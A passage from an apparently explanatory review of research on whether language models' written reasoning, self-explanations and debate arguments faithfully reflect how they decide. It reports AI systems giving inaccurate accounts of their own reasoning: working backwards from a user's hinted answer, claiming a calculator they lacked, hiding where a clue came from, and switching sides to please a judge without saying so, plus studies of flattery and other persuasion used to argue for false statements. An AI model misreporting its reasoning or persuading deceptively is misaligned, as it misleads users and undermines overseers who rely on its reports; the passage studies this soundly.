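Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer depended less on the reasoning with larger models and easier sums. A plausible explanation is that a capable model can already answer an easy question without the written reasoning. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date.

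Written reasoning can be faithful even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a model might identify Jupiter internally by its fast rotation and then write a sentence about that rotation. The sentence would accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even though deleting it would not change that answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to distinguish unfaithful reasoning from reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. In its experiments, answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model already had a strong belief about the question, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak.

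A model may change its answer to follow altered reasoning even when it didn't need written reasoning to answer. Cox and colleagues tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning behind a correct answer with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20 percent of cases. Replacing it with mistaken reasoning that led to the opposite answer changed answers more often. On a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers after this second replacement, although written reasoning contributed least to accuracy on that task.

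The same could be true of a target in *Who Flips?*. If it changes its answer from Jupiter after reading an argument about orbital speed, this does not show that it first reasoned about orbits, or that the argument identified a flaw in how it reached Jupiter, since it may not have written out any steps to attack.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single reasoning steps and also tracks the model's internal states to distinguish a real breakdown in the reasoning from a superficial change in the output.

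### Looking inside the model

The earlier example of Claude working backwards from an incorrect hint comes from research in which Anthropic traced individual computations. Suppose a model has to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, cannot calculate the cosine, and learns that the user got 4. It can divide 4 by 5 to get 0.8, write that the cosine is 0.8, then multiply by five and appear to confirm the user's result. The written steps look as if they produced the answer, although the model used the answer to choose the cosine.

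In the earlier cosine example, where the prompt suggested no answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and seems simply to have guessed. These are studies of single prompts, so they show that a model can reason backwards, not how often it does. (Claude's account of its addition method, which also differed from the traced computation, came after the answer and belongs with self-explanations.)

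To find out how often a model has settled on an answer before it reasons, researchers use *probes*. A probe is a simple calculation that tries to read a piece of information from a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. Cox and colleagues built theirs from 500 training questions for each task. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its reasoning, and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer with yes and with no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

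w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w. A high score predicts yes. The researchers report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for all five models on the tasks about anachronisms and social behaviour. It ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 on a task about the plausibility of statements about sport. It was lowest on logical deduction, from 0.688 to 0.878, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. So the probe could predict the answer mainly on tasks where the reasoning did little to improve accuracy.

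A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When pushed towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

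The invented basketball career is the closest of these results to the Mercury argument, since something other than the evidence set the conclusion and the model supplied a premise to fit. However, Cox and colleagues note that part of the effect may come from forcing the answer directly, because they applied the push at every token, including those of the final answer. In another experiment, with a reasoning model, they could still read the answer in advance to some extent but had little success in changing it.

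An answer that a probe can read is also not necessarily one the model has decided on. Cox and colleagues think that their probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a probe may detect what the model is about to write rather than the answer it will settle on. It also describes conflicting results from other 2026 work. In one study, final answers were readable early on easy MMLU questions, while in another, precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the reasoning ended. Differences in difficulty could explain some of this conflict.

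### When the task is too hard to do without writing

A model that can answer at once doesn't need to write out its reasoning, but if a problem is too long for that, the model has to store intermediate results in the text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applies this argument to hint tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

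METR first measured how hard each clue was. It asked the model to find the answer from the clue alone, without written reasoning, and estimated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. It called a clue trivial if that probability was at least 99 percent, and said the clue required a chain of thought if the probability was at most 1 percent. The professor's opinion was trivial for every model tested. A harder clue gives the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser.

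METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B had failed in ten out of ten attempts, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it had deciphered the clue nor mentioned using one.

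This result depends on a looser definition of faithfulness than the one in most hint tests. In METR's example, the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under the looser definition because the model shows the calculation, even though it lies about where the calculation came from. When METR checked only whether models acknowledged the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues.

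METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains of thought and judge whether the model had used a clue. It detected 99.3 percent of the runs with clues and correctly judged that 96.2 percent of the runs without them had not used one. It did well even with trivial clues, which models often failed to acknowledge. These figures may slightly overstate o3's accuracy, because runs with clues used problems that the model could not solve, while runs without them used problems that it had solved at least once, and o3 saw the problem in both cases. The unnatural prompt that METR needed to make the models use the clues reliably could also have made them mention the clues more often.

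The algebra problems of Lanham and colleagues and the deduction task of Cox and colleagues fit the same argument, since the written reasoning mattered most where the model could do least without it. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) add evidence from a model's activations. They asked Qwen3-4B to judge requests for music playlists, some of them hateful or harmful, and inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. At each step they measured how closely the activations matched a direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. The flawed step shifted this measure slightly and briefly in easy cases, but for several steps in hard cases. However, they defined hard cases as those in which a flawed step made the model's results worse, so some lasting internal change was to be expected.

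### From a hint to an assigned position

An assigned position resembles a very strong hint, because in both cases the model is given an answer and writes text that supports it. The findings on invented premises and backward reasoning show that models can write such support without being asked. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examines a practice between giving a hint and assigning a position, in which a model receives the answer and then generates reasoning that leads to it. The paper treats text that merely justifies the given answer as a defect, partly because such text may be used to train other models.

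The percentages from hint tests do not apply to arguments that a model is instructed to write. In hint tests, failing to mention the cue counts as a fault because the model presents the answer as the result of its own reasoning. The writer of the Mercury argument was openly told to defend Mercury, so leaving that instruction unmentioned is part of following it. A hinted model also gives the hinted answer as its own, whereas the writer may still hold that Jupiter has the shortest day. An experimenter could test whether it does with a probe trained on the writer's ordinary answers. If the probe still indicated Jupiter while the model argued for Mercury, that would be evidence that the writer had kept its view. If the probe indicated Mercury, the result would be harder to interpret, since the probe might only have detected that the model was about to write the word.

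If the experimenter deletes the sentence about orbital speed and lets the model continue, the argument will still conclude in favour of Mercury, because the prompt requires it. The truncation test would therefore class the argument as entirely post hoc, but that result is due to the prompt and is not evidence about the model.

The argument from difficulty partly applies here. The assigned conclusion is in the prompt, much like a trivial clue, so the writer needs no written steps to reach it. But finding support for it can be hard. To make a wrong answer to an algebra problem look derived, the writer has to find a false step that leads to exactly that number. If the writer could reason in writing first, which Nikeghbal and colleagues did not allow, it might list several possible errors and choose the one that is hardest to notice. METR's results give some reason to expect such notes to be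 informative when the search is difficult. The notes could show how the writer chose its points, which would bear on the strategy claim.

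## Whether explanations written after an answer are accurate

Researchers can test a self-explanation by checking whether it correctly describes how the model behaves. If a model classifies a patient as at risk and gives his age as the reason, and the explanation is accurate, changing his age should change the classification more often than changing a detail the model called unimportant. Researchers can't test the explanation by deleting one of its sentences and checking whether the answer changes, because the explanation usually comes after the answer.

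When a model explains an answer it has already given, the conclusion is settled before it writes its reasons, as it is when the model argues an assigned position. But the model chose the answer itself, so there is a real decision for the explanation to describe.

### Predicting a model's other answers

A *simulatability* test measures how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test in five steps:

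1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a related question that differs in at most two details.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first model's answer to the original one. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation in view.
5. The researchers put the related question to the first model and check both predictions.

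Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. Suppose the predictor is right in 70 percent of cases without the explanation and 79 percent with it. The normalised gain is 30 percent, because accuracy rose by 9 points out of a possible 30. A rise from 90 to 93 percent gives the same result, because in both cases the explanation removes three in ten of the predictor's errors. If the explanation misleads the predictor and accuracy falls from 70 to 64 percent, the gain is −20 percent.

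The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Others were moral dilemmas about whether a car should swerve. The related questions came from the same datasets, which avoids the odd inputs that editing a text can create. The researchers averaged the results of five models that acted as predictors. They also randomized whether a model wrote its answer or its explanation first, so the results cover explanations written before the answer as well as after it.

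Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers asked two models the questions repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

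Larger models did not always give better explanations. The gain rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of capability. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8 percent across all models on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas.

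The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. Among the ten models they report figures for, this happened in between 5.8 percent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1 percent (the smallest Qwen model) of cases. In one example, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

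The wider pattern does not suggest that concealment is the main cause of misleading explanations, although that example looks like a concealed preference. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the related question changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

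Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a much smaller benefit in reading comprehension. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while chains of thought raised it by 18.4 to 24.0. A sentence quoting the part of the passage with the most measured influence on the answer raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

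The design may explain much of the difference. Two medical cases call for the same kind of judgement, so the reasons for one diagnosis are relevant to the next. But questions about a passage may share only the passage, in which case a short justification of one answer is little help in predicting another. A chain of thought can also help by supplying facts. In one example, the predictor had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage did not mention such an office, which is very informative about the passage but reveals little about how the model makes decisions.

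### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might improve predictions only because it describes the case sensibly, which any competent model could do. Mayne and colleagues therefore tested whether models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, a comparison adapted from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the normalised gain with each kind of explanation, averaged over three models per family.

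| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

General skill at writing explanations cannot account for this pattern, because all five families did worse with borrowed explanations. If skill were the cause, the families with the weakest explanations would have gained from borrowing better ones. The difference appeared even in the Gemma models, which do not produce a chain of thought, though it was smallest there. Reasoning models might have an advantage because they can consult their own chain of thought when they explain an answer.

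A model's own explanations help a predictor slightly more than explanations borrowed from other models. Borrowed explanations produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain, so a predictor can get most of the same information from any capable model that reached the same answer. Hong and Roth found a larger gap for chains of thought. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

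Neither result shows that a model observes its own computation. A model might give unusual weight to cholesterol both when it diagnoses heart disease and when it explains the diagnosis. Its explanation would then help a predictor more than another model's would, even though the model had only repeated the same tendency.

The same pattern could appear in an argument for an assigned position, and researchers could use the simulatability test to look for it. They would give the predictor the Mercury argument and have it predict how the model that wrote the argument would answer a related question, such as which of Saturn, Mercury and Venus has the shortest day. A predictor that treated the argument as the writer's own view would predict Mercury, but a writer that has accurate rotation periods would answer Saturn, so the argument would lower the predictor's accuracy. The borrowed explanations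 in the table don't show whether this would happen, because they came only from models that had given the same answer as the model being predicted.

### Editing the input until the answer changes

In a counterfactual test, the model explains its answer by showing what would have changed it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked a model to answer a question, then to revise the question so that its answer would change to a specified alternative. They then gave the model the revised question and called the revision *valid* if the model answered with that alternative.

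In one example, Ken puts two pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds two more pounds of jelly beans, and finally doubles the weight with gummy worms. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered that the box weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the first two pounds to three, when 3.5 would have been correct. The answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

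The researchers tested seven models on six datasets. Most models usually made valid edits, but on mathematics problems like this one, most did so less than 10% of the time. The rate rose considerably when the model could still see the original answer and the request for an edit while answering the revised problem. The model was then more likely to give the number it had just been told to aim for, even though the arithmetic was the same, so the test has to be run in a fresh session.

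A valid edit may still show very little about the model. On the planet question, changing "day" to "year" would make the answer Mercury. A model could propose that edit because it knows some astronomy, without knowing how it had arrived at Jupiter. The test shows more about self-knowledge when the answer depends on where the particular model sets a cutoff.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used questions of this kind. One asked whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers put all 1,920 combinations of age and education to each model, which showed them exactly where its answer changed. They could then compare the model's edit with the smallest edit that would have worked:

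excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest case with the other answer

Distances run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the span of the whole dataset. If the answer would have changed at a distance of 0.10 and the model moved the case by 0.26, the excess is 0.16.

When models were asked only for an edit that would change the answer, they usually succeeded by changing far too much. OpenAI's o3 produced valid edits every time, with an average excess of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 percent of cases.

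When the researchers asked models for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97.1 to 36.3 percent. Across all seven models and three datasets, the edit matched a smallest possible one in 14.9 percent of cases. The researchers also reworded the income task fifty times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 percent of its failed edits also failed under every other wording, so a decision boundary that shifts with wording does not explain these failures.

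These results are compatible with the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because a model may be able to name the facts that matter to its answer without knowing how much those facts would have to change for its answer to change. The later study also tested newer models.

The way researchers ask for an edit can make it look more sensible but less accurate as an explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences whose logical relation the models had classified. Human annotators had already marked the words they considered evidence for the right answer. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to identify the reasons for its answer first, then edit only those parts of the text. Compared with other prompts, this one led to smaller edits that fell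 more often on the marked words but changed the model's own answer less often. The researchers conclude that such edits may reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drove the model's decision.

In this study, each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. But a larger model is also better at writing a convincing negative review, which would change almost any model's answer. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test each model on another model's edits, as the simulatability study did with explanations.

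### Explanations that alter the decision

Asking a model to explain its choice can change that choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer a survey on affordable housing as residents with a given political party and housing situation. In one experiment, three models answered four questions about whether they supported a development near their home or two miles away. The researchers asked for the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, or the explanation followed by the choice. The table shows how often each explanation format produced a different choice from asking for the choice alone, based on 360 comparisons per model and format.

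| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The first column is a control, because the model makes its choice before it writes any explanation. It shows how often a model's choice changed by chance or because the prompt announced that an explanation would follow. For Qwen and Gemma, writing the explanation first clearly affected the choice. For Phi, most of the changes would probably have occurred anyway.

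Support also fell overall in two of the models, by 0.36 points on a four-point scale for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen. Explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. This might explain why support fell, but the experiment did not test whether mentioning distance caused the new choices.

An explanation obtained this way may accurately describe the choice that follows it. But it does not describe the choice the model would have made if nobody had asked for reasons, which may be the one an experimenter wants to understand. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly argue that a faithful explanation requires the decision to be separate from the writing of the explanation.

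Having a model write notes before it decides can improve its decision. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models judge which of two summaries was better. In the main experiments, a single model had written both summaries as paraphrases of the same content, so a tie was the sensible verdict. Judges that gave a verdict first and a brief explanation afterwards almost never declared a tie. When they had to write notes with quotations first and base their verdict only on those notes, they declared a tie in about 82 to 94 percent of cases.

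The researchers also labeled the summaries as written by a language model or by an older kind of program. Misleading labels hardly changed the verdicts of judges that gave a verdict before explaining it. But the researchers report that these judges largely rewrote their explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. If so, a judge can give quite different reasons for the same decision, and a reader can't tell which of them mattered.

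The size of that effect is uncertain. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite, the average difference between explanations was about 0.75 to 0.81. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by the study's formula, so these figures would imply that two explanations of the same verdict were nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe. Any change to a prompt can also alter a model's wording. Explanations that shifted towards whatever the label implied would be stronger evidence of rationalisation. About 43 percent of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned that way, but the figure was 10 percent or less for three of the five models. The measure also counts explanations that would have leaned that way without a label.

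### Training models to name what influenced them

If models explain themselves poorly because nothing in their training rewards accuracy, different training might help. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. In one example, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model is asked whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. If the model answers "to be helpful" but switches to "to take credit" when Jordan *secretly* stays late, an accurate explanation of the second answer should mention the word "secretly".

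Let I be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise. The model earns a reward of 1 when I and M agree and nothing when they differ. Over a whole dataset, the score is the correlation between the two:

φ = Corr(I, M)

If the word changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the model's explanations mention it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the other 50, then φ = 0.6. A model can't raise φ by always or never mentioning the word, because its explanations would then give no information about when the word influenced the answer.

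The researchers compared two kinds of training. The first trained the models on correct answers to a yes-or-no question about whether the inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But this training did not teach them to report the word's influence when explaining a decision, and they often wrote that the word had not affected it. The second kind used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded explanations more likely, and raised the correlation between the word's influence on a decision and its mention in the explanation to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

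So a model may still be able to identify an influence that its explanation left out, if asked directly. But training on one kind of influence helped little with another. After training with random words, Llama scored 0.18 on hints such as a teacher's opinion, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

These scores are limited evidence of introspection for three reasons. Before training, the researchers recorded which words changed the model's answers, but they did not measure how far training altered those answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model's decisions moving towards the old records. The reward also depends only on whether the explanation mentions the word, so a model could earn it while inventing the rest of the explanation. Finally, a model might learn which words, such as "secretly", tend to sway a reader, without using any information about itself. Researchers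 could check this by training a different model to predict the same influences. If it did equally well, the first model's success would not be evidence of privileged access.

Ordinary training may already help somewhat. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* analyzes saved versions of the model Olmo 3, and the results suggest that its explanations became more useful to predictors during the later stages of training.

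### Where the sceptics and the positive result disagree

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have access to the process behind their answers, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents the advantage of a model's own explanations over those from other models as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. This advantage shows that a model's own account contains some information that other models' accounts lack, but not where that information comes from. A repeated habit would produce the same result without any access to the process. Researchers could test for access by altering what a model relies on internally, leaving the prompt unchanged, and checking whether its explanation changes to match.

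The other dispute is over how to test faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that change the input and watch the answer, because models vary from run to run, react to trivial changes in wording and may ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. They also warn that artificial inputs can contain patterns that a model exploits. Some of these objections apply only weakly to the simulatability study, which took its related questions from existing datasets and estimated the effect of inconsistent answers. Each prediction with an explanation also had a matching prediction without one, so oddities in the model's behaviour affected both. The position paper leaves out simulatability on the grounds that the concept is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

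In the simulatability study, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model, whereas the stricter definition requires it to describe the process behind the answer. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 can meet the first definition while failing the second. An observer who believed the account would correctly predict Claude's answers to other sums it gets right, so those answers would never reveal that the account is wrong.

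By Wang's standard for explanations of human decisions, text that helps predict a choice does not count as an explanation until researchers have ruled out weaker alternatives, such as a narrator that knows the choice and writes plausible reasons for it. A model from another family that gave the same answer is one such alternative. Applied here, the standard suggests that the evidence for self-knowledge is the 1.7 to 4.3 points by which self-explanations beat those from such a model, not the full predictive gain of up to 36.5 percent.

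Wang also requires anyone claiming to have an explanation to say what it explains. A self-explanation explains the model's choice of answer, while the Mercury argument could only explain the writer's choice of supporting points.

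## Whether an argument shows the writer's beliefs and persuasive strategy

A model assigned a position still chooses which points to make in support of it. That choice might depend on whether the model agrees with the position, or on what it expects will persuade its reader. Researchers can study belief by recording the model's view before it argues, and strategy by assigning a strategy or changing what they tell the model about its reader.

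### What the debaters believed

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty were contested questions of opinion. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had to take a clear stance in at most 50 words. Only 145 questions passed the paraphrase check described earlier.

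The researchers also asked each question six times and computed the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of answers in each of three categories, which are the two stances and a failure to take either. H is 0 when all of a model's answers fall in one category and about 1.10 when they are spread evenly across the three. Average H ranged from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3. When one answer in six differs from the other five, H is 0.45, and GPT-4o never scored higher than that on any question.

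So the stances were very stable, but Carro and colleagues still call their measure of belief relatively weak. "Belief" here means only the stance a model takes consistently when nobody has asked it to persuade anyone.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before some debates, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend. They told it the goal was to convince the judge, and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own stance. In one example, the model put duty above retribution, and the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

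Models often switched to the side that this judge would favour, but they rarely switched when the researchers left out the description. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) in both debate and *consultancy*, where a single model argues and the judge questions it. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Only the description of the judge had changed, so that change must have caused the extra switches. Debaters did not have to disclose this in their speeches. The prompts told them to stay consistent with their stance, use logic and persuasive rhetoric, and never concede. A model that had switched sides to please a vindictive judge could therefore argue for retribution on its merits, giving reasons unrelated to why it took that side. This is an inference from the design, because Carro and colleagues did not report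 whether any speech mentioned the reason for the choice.

### Persuasive success and rated quality

The judge in the debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than the four debaters. The researchers had described a personality for the judge to the debaters, but they did not give the judge that personality and told it to be objective. In the main format, every pair of models debated every question, with three turns each, and each model defended both sides.

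The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The predicted probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

o3 came first with a rating of 110.7, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (12.9), GPT-4o (−35.3) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (−88.3). The gap of 199 points between o3 and Gemini predicts that o3 wins 76 percent of their debates, and it actually won 80 percent.

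Each model then received two ratings, one for defending its own stance and one for defending the opposite. All four models had higher ratings for their own stance. In a second format, where one debater could read the other's speech before replying, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini but large for GPT-4o. Claude was about as persuasive as o3 when both defended their own stances, but it fell behind overall because it did much worse when defending the opposite stance. All four models also won more often in consultancy when they defended their own stance.

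However, a clear and well-supported argument is no sign that its writer believes it. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of speeches by the same model on the same question, one for that model's own stance and one against it, without knowing which was which. It preferred the speeches against the model's own stance for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more combative, picking the other speech as less attacking in about 54 percent of pairs. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether this applies to language models.

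The advantage in persuasion may come from the judge's prior views and the choice of questions rather than from belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it in 84.5 percent of judgments in the main format and 77.7 percent in consultancy, and the researchers conclude that its prior views played a substantial part. Some of the dilemmas also have an answer that most models would share, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A debater that defends its own stance on such a question is also defending the easier side, which Haiku already prefers. This could also explain the quality ratings, since a writer with a weak case needs more evidence and examples.

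The description of the judge may have distorted the results further. In consultancy, the prompts told the model to convince a judge who would favour the opposite of the model's own stance. A model arguing against its own stance was therefore writing for a sympathetic judge, when the actual judge was neutral and would not be persuaded by, for example, an appeal to a love of revenge.

Comparing two models on questions where they hold opposite stances would help to separate these explanations. Both models would defend the same side before the same judge, so the merits of that side could not favour either model. If the model that agreed with the side won more often than its general skill predicts, its belief would be the likelier cause. Until someone makes that comparison, the results are consistent with belief affecting how often a model persuades the judge, but do not establish it. Even then,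 the effect would be a difference in win rates over many debates, which nobody could detect from a single speech.

### Beliefs written into the prompt

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, varied the belief assigned to a persuader while having it argue for the same conclusion each time a case was used. The 46 cases came from professional ethics, such as whether someone acts in bad faith by selling an insurance policy. The persuader's prompt contained a *belief box*, which was either empty or stated that it believed this conclusion or the opposite one, with a strength of 1 or 5. The target was instructed to be very open-minded and began by believing the opposite of the persuader's conclusion at strength 5. It rated the strength of its belief repeatedly over four rounds of debate.

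In all three models tested, persuaders with a strong belief in their conclusion weakened the target's belief more than those with a weak belief did. A strong belief in the opposite conclusion made Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o-mini less persuasive than a weak one, but made Phi-4 slightly more persuasive. Llama-3.3 was also less persuasive with no stated belief than with a weak belief that its conclusion was false, which is hard to explain if persuasiveness simply follows belief.

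A belief of this kind is an instruction. Deleting the line removes the belief but leaves whatever view the model itself has of the insurance case, which Bilgin and colleagues did not measure. A persuader that has to argue for one conclusion while its prompt states that it firmly believes the opposite has conflicting instructions, and it may argue half-heartedly as a way of following both. The advantage of the method is that the side never changes, so its merits cannot explain the result. Carro and colleagues measured something closer to a model's own view but could not isolate its effect. The belief box does isolate an effect, but of something closer to a role.

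### Strategies assigned or planned in advance

If an experimenter tells a writer which strategy to use, we seem to know the strategy. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models eleven strategies from psychology and had them argue for false statements, such as that the author Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). Each model both wrote the arguments and served as the target. The table shows how often three of the models accepted the false statement, for four of the strategies and for a prompt that gave no strategy.

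| Instruction to the writer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% |
| Fluency | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% |

The instruction clearly affected the outcome. But these figures group arguments by the instruction the writer received, which may not be the strategy it used. The two or three examples printed in the paper match their instructions, but they are too few to show how often the thousands of arguments did. In one example, GPT-4o was told to use authority, and it introduced itself as "a recognized scholar specializing in European cultural history" and cited a research institute in Paris.

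The models may also have sometimes departed from the strategy they were assigned. Ju and colleagues later trained the three models on pairs of arguments, one that had persuaded the target and one that had failed. After training, Llama's success rate when told to use flattery rose from 20.8 to 33.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the model had begun to mix in the strengths of other strategies, which would mean that its "flattery" arguments did not rely on flattery alone.

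Ju and colleagues had GPT-4o label the strategy used in each argument written without an assigned one. It labelled 71 percent of Llama's arguments as relying on argument quality. After training, that share fell slightly to 67 percent, while the number labelled as using fluency rose from 33 to 59 out of 1,919. The researchers know that the model's choices shifted partly because training rewarded whatever had worked on the target before, but nobody could learn this from the arguments alone, even with accurate labels.

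Another way to know the strategy is to have a model write it down first. Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, built a system that does this in stages:

1. One component analyses the claim and looks up background information.
2. A second describes the audience, including its objections, its values and the beliefs behind them.
3. A planner divides the argument into subtopics. It assigns each one a function, such as logic, emotion or credibility, and notes an objection to answer.
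4. A writer turns the plan into an argument.
5. An evaluator scores the draft, and the system revises its weakest aspects.

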